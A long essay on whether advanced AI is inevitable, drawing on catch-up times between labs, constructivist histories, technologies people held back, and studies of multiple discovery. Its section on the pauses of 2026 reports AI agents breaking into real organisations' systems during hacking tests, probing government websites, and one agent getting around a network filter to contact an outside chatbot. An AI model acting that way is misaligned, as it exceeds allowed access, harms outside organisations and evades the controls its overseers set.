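Once one company has trained a powerful model, others soon match it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months that December. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

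These estimates come from different sets of tests, so they are not directly comparable. They may also make the followers look better than they are, because a developer can train a model to score highly on well-known tests without making it equally good at everything else.

Even if a dozen companies can all build advanced AI within a year, that does not show that almost any society would, because the companies that catch up are not independent inventors. They are like the aphids and spider mites that got their pigment genes from fungi instead of evolving them separately.

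- Nearly all of them build on the transformer, which they learned about from Google's paper.
- Researchers move between companies and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.
- Most developers have trained their models on chips designed by Nvidia, or on similar chips made in the same few factories.
- They can also train a new model on an older one's answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford took a small model from Meta and trained it on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model. This cost them less than $600, and in a small comparison people liked its answers about as much as those of the OpenAI model.

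Even a company that copied nothing would know that building AI was possible and roughly how much computing it took, which saves years of trying things that don't work. So today's developers together may be closer to one independent trial than to a dozen. To learn how often societies invent AI, we would need to compare societies with computers that had never heard of each other's work, and no such societies exist.

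The catch-up times are much better evidence about what would happen if one company stopped. Its competitors would probably reach the same point within about a year, an example of Dafoe's mechanism operating over months. A single company can therefore delay advanced AI only slightly by refusing to build it.

The same figures don't show what would happen if all the leading companies stopped at once. The followers have kept up partly because the leaders show them what works and supply answers to train on. Without leaders, they would have to do the slow, expensive exploration themselves, and nobody has measured how fast they can do that.

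### What the machines learn from

Today's language models get most of their knowledge from human writing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need roughly 85,000 years to read that much text.

Besides cheap computing, developers of language models needed an enormous amount of computer-readable text, which people had written for other reasons, mostly to inform, entertain and argue with each other on the internet. Any technological society would have some records, since it could not build on earlier discoveries without them. But it might keep them on paper, guard them closely, or teach mainly by demonstration. Such a society could have fast computers long before it had enough text to train a language model.

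Another species would train its AI on its own records. If elephants had built a civilisation, their AI would have learned from elephants' writing, which might include a great deal about smell and family. That AI might be as capable as ours but differ considerably in its focus, blind spots and behaviour.

Some systems depend much less on their makers. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human, starting with only the rules and playing against itself. Developers now also train language models on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Machines that learned mainly in this way might turn out similar wherever anyone built them, because a valid proof is valid everywhere. But AlphaZero's makers still chose the games, and a computer can't check answers to questions such as what makes a good life.

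## The view that building it remains a choice

Social constructivists think that human choices, interests and institutions shape which technologies exist and what form they take. They mostly argue from detailed histories of single inventions, in which people disagree over several designs without knowing which will last. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman state the general claim that technical facts leave room for more than one design, so the winning design "could have been different".

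### How the bicycle got its shape

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) gives the standard example. Around 1880 the usual bicycle was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, with a huge front wheel and a tiny rear one. Lawson's Bicyclette, whose chain drove the rear wheel, failed commercially, although a linear history would make it the next step towards the modern bicycle. Meanwhile, manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers that now look like dead ends.

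Pinch and Bijker explain the outcome through groups who wanted different things from a bicycle. Sporting cyclists liked the Ordinary. Women were not supposed to ride it, and in 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Women and elderly men also thought high wheels were dangerous. According to Rosen's summary in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the design took nineteen years to settle on low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

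John Dunlop promoted the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Racers on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. On 18 May 1889, Willie Hume used air tyres to win all four cycling events at a sports meeting in Belfast, according to the Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre*. Soon no serious racer would use anything else. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the tyre succeeded as the answer to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. They add that people did not have to judge bicycles by their speed on a track.

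A determinist can reply that air tyres won because they roll with less resistance, as road.cc explains, and no social group could change that. Once cyclists cared about speed, they had little choice about which tyres to use.

The recumbent bicycle is a better case for the constructivists. In 1933 Francis Faure lay back on one and broke a 19-year-old record for the distance ridden in an hour. The next year cycling's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale, excluded recumbents from its races, and they have stayed on the margins of the sport, as Ahmed (2014) describes. The recumbent had passed the same kind of test as the air tyre, but it lost because one organisation could make a rule that applied to every competitor.

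Still, people in this history were choosing between kinds of bicycle, so we can't infer that they might have ended up with none. Similarly, the constructivist histories are good evidence that the form of AI is open, but weaker evidence that people could avoid AI altogether. The two questions are closer for AI than for bicycles, though, because choosing a form of AI can also mean not building advanced AI. A society that built one program to predict the shapes of proteins and another to translate languages, and stopped there, would have AI but not advanced AI.

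### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Some critics think that predictions of inevitable technology mainly benefit the people who make them. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) points to the lecture fees and book contracts that such predictions bring. Audiences get the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided. The essay mainly warns that people who ought to decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology will stop trying, and that the predictions will come true because people believed them.

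The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about technology companies. She argues that presenting AI as a future everyone must race towards makes the companies building it look like the leading edge of progress and countries that hesitate look backward. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. Those researchers describe a lock-in, in which governments that have invested heavily need the investment to pay off.

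Oldenburg and Papyshev also claim that people who fear extinction from AI, people who want to speed AI up, and critics of its present harms all treat its path as fixed. The manifestos they analyse don't support this claim. In theirs, MIRI calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute defends people's right to refuse harmful systems. Both positions assume that people can change the outcome.

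Someone who profits from a prediction may still be right. Oil companies gain from forecasts of rising demand for oil, and demand sometimes rises. The claim about self-fulfilling prophecy is more serious, because beliefs affect what people build. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who doubt that technology drives history but say that influential people's belief in the idea "has real consequences". The belief probably matters most in governments, because a government that thinks a treaty is impossible won't try to negotiate one, while an engineer who refuses to work on AI is easy to replace.

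### Whether "AI" names one thing

Bender's more basic objection is that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term in the 1950s for a grant proposal, as a label for the varied problems they wanted to study. It now covers programs that play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender says these are separate systems built for separate purposes, and that the shared name makes them look like one thing that can learn anything. If she is right, "AI is inevitable" is not a claim about any definite thing. The Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that the more general a technology seems, the harder it is to regulate and the easier it is to assume it is inevitable.

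This argument is a good reply to the loose claim that "AI is coming, so get used to it". A city can, for example, use software to transcribe its meetings and still ban face recognition.

This argument works less well against a claim about what AI will be able to do. Aeroplanes and helicopters fly in quite different ways, but someone in 1850 could sensibly have asked whether people would ever build powered flying machines. Advanced AI is likewise defined here by what it can do, whatever the method. Bender's description also fits recent language models poorly, since a single model can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. She thinks such models only manipulate the form of language, while users imagine a mind behind the words. But a company that replaces its translators with software saves the same amount of money whether or not the software understands anything. Her doubts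 about the systems' reliability are more relevant, because nobody falls behind by refusing a tool that doesn't work.

### Technologies that people held back

According to Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, the most common reply to anyone who suggests not building human-level AI is that it is too useful for people to leave unbuilt. The obvious test is to look for other useful technologies that people decided against.

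AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, collects such cases. Through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for people or institutions that could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a broader list of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more work. Five well-known examples show how much these cases differ.

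| Technology | Who wanted it | What stopped it | How long this has lasted | Who broke ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reproductive cloning | A few fertility doctors and a small religious movement | National bans, medical ethics, high failure rates | Since 1997, when scientists announced the first cloned sheep | Nobody, as far as anyone has confirmed |
| Biological weapons | Several major military powers | American renunciation in 1969, then a treaty | Since 1975, when the treaty took effect | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale |
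| Supersonic airliners | The British, French, Soviet and American governments | Noise, fuel costs, an American ban on supersonic flights over land | No passenger service since 2003 | Nobody |
| Nuclear power | Electricity companies and many governments | Public opposition, referendums, costly regulation | In Italy since 1990, in Germany since 2023 | Many countries never joined in |
| Nuclear weapons in countries that gave up their programmes | Governments afraid of their neighbours | Pressure and protection from allies, cost, a treaty | Decades in most cases | North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 |

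The ban on human cloning has held, but there has been little reason to break it. When researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies, which they announced in 2018. Few doctors would accept those odds for human patients, and a country gains little from cloned citizens. A related ban failed to stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced, also in 2018, that he had edited the genes of twin girls and later went to prison for it.

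Supersonic airliners are an even weaker example of restraint, because airlines found them expensive to run. A government can also easily reconsider a ban that seemed settled. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban.

The ban on biological weapons shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody checks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States could give up its biological weapons fairly easily because it had nuclear ones.

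Nuclear power is better evidence that people will give up something valuable. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that resisted it gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The restraint also reinforced itself. Rick Korzekwa says in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction from about 1970. Companies then learned less about how to build them cheaply and safely, so reactors stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. But the restraint has always been local. France came to get most of its electricity from reactors while its neighbour Italy had none.

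Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent for restraint under the military competition that determinists stress. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Sweden worked towards a bomb until the 1960s. South Africa built six and dismantled them. So governments facing real rivals have given up an extremely valuable weapon. However, many of them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Restraint has also only limited how many countries have the bomb, without stopping the first ones from building it, whereas the dispute about advanced AI is over whether anyone builds it at all.

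Scientists can hold a technology back even earlier, before anyone knows whether it works. One proposal for cooling the planet is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most climate scientists oppose research on the proposal, which makes funding hard to get, and environmental groups have campaigned against particular experiments. This restraint depends on only a few people. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers increased more than twentyfold within two years.

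### What the cases are worth

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they planned but never built. His examples of abandoned projects include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

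That bias is real, but lists like his can have the opposite one. His examples include the Tokugawa ban on firearms, which seems to be largely a myth. He also says that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars' short range seems at least as good an explanation. And we can't work out how often restraint succeeds from a list of restrained technologies unless we also know how many equally tempting ones people built.

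It is also unclear how tempted anyone was to pursue the technologies in AI Impacts' cases, which AI Impacts treats as the biggest reason to doubt them. A company that builds a nuclear reactor, for example, can't charge most of the people who benefit from the cleaner air, whereas a company that sells AI can charge its customers directly.

### What makes AI easier or harder to hold back

Only a few organisations can currently build the most advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. A few governments acting together could therefore cut off the supply of chips and find most of the sites that use them in large numbers.

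One government acting alone can do much less. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones. Inspectors would also need to enter data centres. As AI Impacts points out, people can easily recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, but a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

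The falling need for computing is a bigger problem. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality about every eight months. Suppose advanced AI would take a million chips today, and inspectors can find any site with more than 10,000. Developers would have to cut the requirement a hundredfold to escape notice, which would take about four and a half years at that pace, or less if chips also improved. A ban might slow this progress by stopping the experiments through which researchers find better methods, much as building fewer reactors slowed progress in nuclear power. But inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

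Software is also much easier to copy than a reactor. A trained model is a set of files, and once someone has published or stolen it, nobody can reliably get it back. Running millions of copies would still take many chips, so controls on hardware would limit what a thief could do with it.

The money in AI may also make it harder to give up. Maas finds that countries and companies have most readily given up a technology when it took a long time to develop and brought no profit along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, and many of them compete. Bender cites an estimate that worldwide investment in AI reached $252 billion in 2024.

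Restraint might also have to be more complete for AI than for other technologies. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one. AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, in which case norms and regulations as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

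Anthropic also had incidents, in which its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators might find a reason to stop, but their presence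 alone doesn't slow development.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended the run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer when agents probed American government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

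Its competitors carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This change reflects the competitive pressure that determinists describe.

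### Choice or only delay

The pauses show that companies can stop quickly, even when it costs them money, but not that they could refuse to build advanced AI, because none of them was trying to. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular activities to fix particular problems, and meant to continue afterwards. No one tested whether all the leading developers could stop together, which is the kind of restraint that would matter most.

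A determinist could say that the older cases are also only delays, and the record is too short to prove otherwise. Human cloning has the strongest record, with no confirmed breach in 29 years. But a ban with a 10% chance of failing each year would still have about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so we can't confidently rule out even a failure rate that high. If the chance of failure were 1% each year, a ban would have a 75% chance of lasting 29 years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

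These figures assume the chance of failure stays the same. It could fall if people came to see a technology as shameful, as most now see biological weapons. For advanced AI it would probably rise unless governments kept tightening the rules, because each year more people could afford to break them.

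## When inventions are made more than once

Determinists rely heavily on multiple discovery, the sociologists' term for several people reaching the same idea independently. How often this happens also matters to anyone who wants to hold a technology back, since stopping one inventor achieves little if ten others are close to the same invention.

### Why a list gives no rate

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Priestley and Scheele both discovered oxygen, and four astronomers reported sunspots in about 1611.

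In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton argued from such cases that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had made a stronger claim in 1961, that all discoveries are in principle multiple and those made only once need a special explanation. One of his cases was Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left many of his results unpublished when he died in 1810. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

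Merton's view allows for genius. He thought a great scientist does the work of many lesser ones. If the great scientist had never lived, the others would have made the same discoveries between them, though presumably later.

Ogburn and Thomas's list shows that multiple discovery happens, but not how often, because they did not count the discoveries that only one person made. Their 150 multiples would be half of all comparable discoveries in the period if there were 300, but one in 2,000 if there were 300,000. Even a count of single discoveries would be hard to interpret, because other people might have made the same discoveries if they hadn't already known about them. Merton also admitted that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed.

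Some inventions that seem to have been made separately may not be independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) looked for subtler influence among engineers from 53 firms who met about every two months to develop mobile phone standards. Inventions from different firms were up to about five times as likely to be similar if their inventors had attended the same meeting.

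### Counting the discoveries made once

To get a rate, researchers have to start with all the discoveries in a field and then look for repeats. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects several attempts to do this. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, by Brian Potter (2025), later added his own count, shown in the last row of the table.

| Sample | What counted as a repeat | Share |
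| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | Someone else got there first | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams finished before either published | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% or less |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |
| 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | A second success or near-success | 38% |

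The first row comes from a survey by Warren Hagstrom, who found that 1.2% of scientists had already lost the race on their current project. Clancy assumes these scientists were halfway through their projects on average, so he doubles the figure. Hagstrom also found that 63% had lost a race at some point in their careers. The two results are compatible, because someone with a 2.5% chance of losing on each project would have about a 63% chance of losing at least once in 40 projects. This may be why multiple discovery seems so common to scientists even though it affects few of their projects.

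The protein study gives the most reliable figure for ordinary science. Biologists who work out a protein's shape must usually deposit it in a public database before they can publish, and the database keeps it secret until publication, typically for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore find cases in which two teams had worked out the shape of the same or a very similar protein without seeing each other's results. In the published version, 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%, were in such a race. The 2.9% figure comes from an early draft.

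Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that another team would beat them between submission and publication. The average estimate was 27%, but the rate in the database was about 3%. Evidently, researchers can greatly overestimate how many rivals are about to make the same discovery.

Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers kept using. Of the 3,488 terms they found, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may have had the same author, so Clancy thinks the share introduced independently is nearer 2 or 3%.

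Patent contests almost certainly understate how often inventions are made more than once. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, and the patent office held a formal contest when two applications claimed the same invention. There were 1,329 decisions in such contests, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications. But many rival inventors never reached a contest, because they found the earlier patent and gave up or had their application rejected as not new. Clancy estimates from those rejections that later applicants reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions within a decade. He puts little weight on this estimate because some of the applicants may have been copying.

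Potter's rate is far higher because he looked only at inventions that changed history. He took them from a list on Wikipedia and checked each for rival inventors. In 105 of the 190 cases, or 55%, someone else had at least made a serious attempt or described a design that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, or 38%, someone else succeeded or came close. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both built jet engines in the 1930s, for example, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel. Potter had to judge whether inventors had influenced each other, and he expects that he made some mistakes, but errors in a few cases could not bring 38% close to 3%.

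### How long a missed discovery stays missed

Simultaneous discovery is only indirect evidence about rediscovery, the later making of a discovery that someone missed, lost or never shared. Clancy estimates one from the other. Suppose a scientist abandons an idea, and in each later year there is a chance r that someone else publishes it. The chance that nobody has done so after t years is:

(1 − r)<sup>t</sup>

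If the discovery has a 2% chance of being made each year, the chance that it has not been made after 20 years is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%. With a yearly chance of 3% it is 54%, and with 10% it is 12%. The table extends his calculation to longer periods.

| Chance of rediscovery each year | Still missing after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
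| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 3% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

If these rates are right, even a typical discovery would probably reappear within a century. A discovery could therefore have been inevitable even if losing its discoverer would have delayed it by a generation.

Clancy turns the 2 to 3% chance per project into a yearly rate by assuming that a project takes a year. If projects take two years, the chance that a discovery is still missing after 20 years rises to 74 to 82%. But the protein data suggest that the yearly rate may be too low, because Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the few months between finishing and publishing. If that wait averages four months, the yearly rate is about 9%, and the chance of a 20-year gap is only 16%. That 9% may overstate the rate for other fields, since structural biologists have unusually well-defined problems and use much the same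 methods.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate. The rate could rise as related discoveries make the missing one easier to see, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

An average rate can hide large differences between ideas. Suppose one idea in ten has a 25% chance of rediscovery each year and the other nine have none. The average is 2.5%, but 90% of the ideas stay missing forever. If every idea had a 2.5% chance, only 8% would still be missing after a century. We therefore need to know which ideas people are likely to find again.

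### Importance that people can see in advance

A problem attracts more researchers if its solution would obviously matter, and each extra group is another chance of success. Hill and Stein tested this in other work that Clancy describes. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only information available before work on it began, because a race might itself make a protein famous. Proteins with higher predictions attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In a doctoral thesis, Carolyn Stein (2021) reports that scientists also finished the more promising structures faster but did lower-quality work.

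Clancy concludes that the broad course of science and technology would be hard to change, but that the details could easily have been different. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley similarly says that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

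Potter is less worried about these surprises. His list includes some, such as electrical induction, and repeats were still common overall. He accepts that this is weak evidence because he didn't calculate separate rates for inventions whose value was obvious beforehand and those whose value wasn't.

The history of AI includes both multiple discoveries and surprises. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each number in a neural network, is clearly a multiple discovery. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks later that decade, and several people arrived at it again in the 1980s. The transformer looks more like a surprise. Its inventors at Google tested it mainly on translation, and probably few people expected it to lead to programs that write software. Researchers have pursued advanced AI since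 the 1950s, but the particular steps towards it may have been much less obvious.

### Scientists who could not share their work

People who have heard of a discovery can't make it independently, so the most useful evidence comes from groups that lost contact with each other. The First World War separated scientists on opposing sides in this way. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

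Clancy describes how Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides in the First World War. Before 1914, scientists in opposing countries worked on similar subjects. Their titles became less alike in every year of the war. This stopped when journals started to arrive again, but the two sides did not fully return to the same subjects.

This suggests that scientists choose their problems partly by reading each other. It is weaker evidence that either side would have missed an important discovery for long, because the war lasted only four years and governments on both sides also pushed their scientists towards military problems.

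For decades, Soviet and American mathematicians had much less contact than usual. From the 1930s, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that did important work on probability. One of his students, Vladimir Arnold, started a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times that one problem had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody in America could help. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

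But other results appeared on both sides. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2014) counts Cook's theorem as a simultaneous discovery. The theorem shows that one logic problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Stephen Cook published it in Toronto in 1971, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in Moscow in 1973. The theorem addressed a basic question in computer science, which was growing quickly in both countries, whereas Diaconis's problem probably interested far fewer people.

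Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics after the Cold War had no obvious large effect on the quality of American work. The most important results may have already reached the United States, or both sides may have found them independently.

Secrecy can separate researchers even in allied countries. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented it independently in Massachusetts in 1977, only four years after Cocks. By the time GCHQ revealed his work in 1997, the method was already protecting payments on the internet.

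### The Old World and the Americas

A much longer separation began when people from Asia settled the Americas, probably more than 15,000 years ago. They brought language, fire and stone tools, but nobody anywhere was farming yet. Rising seas later covered the land between Siberia and Alaska. Some contact followed, including a short-lived Norse settlement in Newfoundland, but archaeologists have found no sign that it brought farming, cities or writing to the Americas. The dates below are approximate.

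| Development | Old World (years ago) | Americas (years ago) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farming | 11,000 | 9,000–10,000 |
| Cities | 5,500 | 4,600 |
| Writing | 5,200 | 2,300–2,900 |
| Copper smelting | 7,000 | At least 2,000 |
| Wheels | 5,500, on carts | At least 1,000, on small clay figures |

Farming, cities, writing and metalworking arose twice from the same starting point, which is good evidence that they were likely outcomes for modern humans in suitable places. Farming also began separately in several parts of the Old World, including China and New Guinea.

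Humans existed for nearly 300,000 years without farming, then took it up in several places within a few thousand years. A likely reason is that the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago and left a warmer, steadier climate. Mills and colleagues similarly explain the late arrival of complex life as a quick response to conditions that took a long time to develop.

People in the Old World used wheels for transport, but people in pre-Columbian Mexico apparently did not. Mexican potters put wheels on clay animals, so someone had the idea, but archaeologists have found no carts. Horses had died out in the Americas thousands of years earlier, and llamas lived far away in the Andes and were too small to pull heavy loads. The lack of draft animals can't be the whole explanation, since people can push a barrow themselves. In the Old World, carts appeared from Europe to Mesopotamia within a few centuries,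 and archaeologists disagree about whether more than one society invented them.

The founders of Mechanize cite the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish, but these cover only the early history of technology. No society in the Americas had smelted iron or built an engine by 1492, so we can't tell whether any would have. Australia also counts against their view, since people lived there for at least 50,000 years without building cities or developing writing, perhaps because the continent had unreliable rain and few plants suited to farming.

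### An industrial revolution that happened once

Factories powered by coal and steam first appeared in Britain in the eighteenth century. Other countries got them by buying British machines, hiring British workers and copying what they saw. Samuel Slater memorized the design of an English cotton-spinning machine, left for the United States in 1789, and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island.

Industry spread so fast that no other society had time to industrialise independently. The fact that it started only once is therefore weak evidence that it was unlikely. Similarly, the existence of only one technological species is weak evidence that such species are unlikely if the first one prevents others from arising.

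In the eleventh century, China had large cities, printed books, gunpowder and an iron industry that burned coal, but it did not have an industrial revolution in the next 700 years. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Britain industrialised first because it had expensive workers and cheap coal, so machines that replaced labour by burning fuel paid for themselves there. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 wasted so much fuel that it was worth using mainly at coal mines. Other historians put more weight on Britain's scientific culture and skilled craftsmen. On either account, another country might eventually have developed the same conditions, but nobody can say whether that would have taken 50 years or 1,000.

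This leaves a large gap in the evidence about AI. The determinist claim is about societies that already have science and industry. The Old World and the Americas developed separately, but they came into contact before either had industry. Nearly all of Potter's examples come from the industrial age, but the inventors belonged to one connected civilisation and drew on the same books, machines and markets.

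### What makes rediscovery likely

Even so, the cases suggest that people are likely to make an invention again when six conditions hold: the prerequisites exist, success would bring a visible reward, many able people are searching, they have the means to try, more than one route leads to the goal, and nobody suppresses the work for long. Some inventions came late, or only once, because one of these conditions was missing.

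The transistor could not be built until its prerequisites existed. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a similar device in 1926, but nobody could make materials good enough for it to work. Three physicists at Bell Labs built a working transistor in 1947. Two prerequisites for advanced AI, cheap computing and enormous amounts of text, already exist, and the abilities of current language models suggest that not much else is missing. But a missing idea might be impossible to recognise until someone has it, so we can't be certain that all the prerequisites exist.

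People can overlook a discovery when they don't see its reward. Hardly anyone took notice when Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866. By 1900, biologists knew much more about cells and cared more about how traits pass from parents to offspring, and that year three botanists separately reported similar results. The rewards of AI are easy to see now, but they were less obvious in the 1970s and late 1980s, when disappointing results led governments and investors to cut funding.

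One example of too few searchers is the Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze calculator that Greek craftsmen made about 2,100 years ago to track the Sun and Moon and predict eclipses. Archaeologists have found nothing as complex from the following thousand years. Probably very few people knew both the astronomy and the metalworking it required, so the skill could disappear when a few workshops closed.

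AI has many thousands of researchers, but policy could change how many of them work on the most advanced systems. Merton warned in 1963 that if governments paid only one or two groups to work on a problem, to avoid duplication, its solution might become "anything but inevitable". Suppose each group has a 2% chance a year of finding some necessary method. The chance that no group finds it within five years is below 1% with 50 independent groups, but about 90% with only one. A treaty that moved all advanced research into one international project might therefore cause a long delay, even if its researchers were trying to succeed. The effect would be smaller if the 50 groups had all been trying the same fashionable ideas.

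Some goals are achievable but too expensive for most people to attempt. The United States landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, and no other country has done it. NASA's spending peaked at about 4% of the federal budget, and after the first landing no other country could gain the prestige of being first. Training the largest AI models is also too expensive for most organisations, but costs are falling, and researchers can test many ideas on small models first.

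Porcelain was hard to reinvent because there was only one good recipe, which required a particular kind of white clay and an unusually hot kiln. Cheaper imitations were not as strong. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about the seventh century. Europeans knew for centuries that it was possible, rich buyers wanted it badly, and many people tried to make it, but nobody in Europe succeeded until 1708, when Johann Böttger and Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus did so in Saxony.

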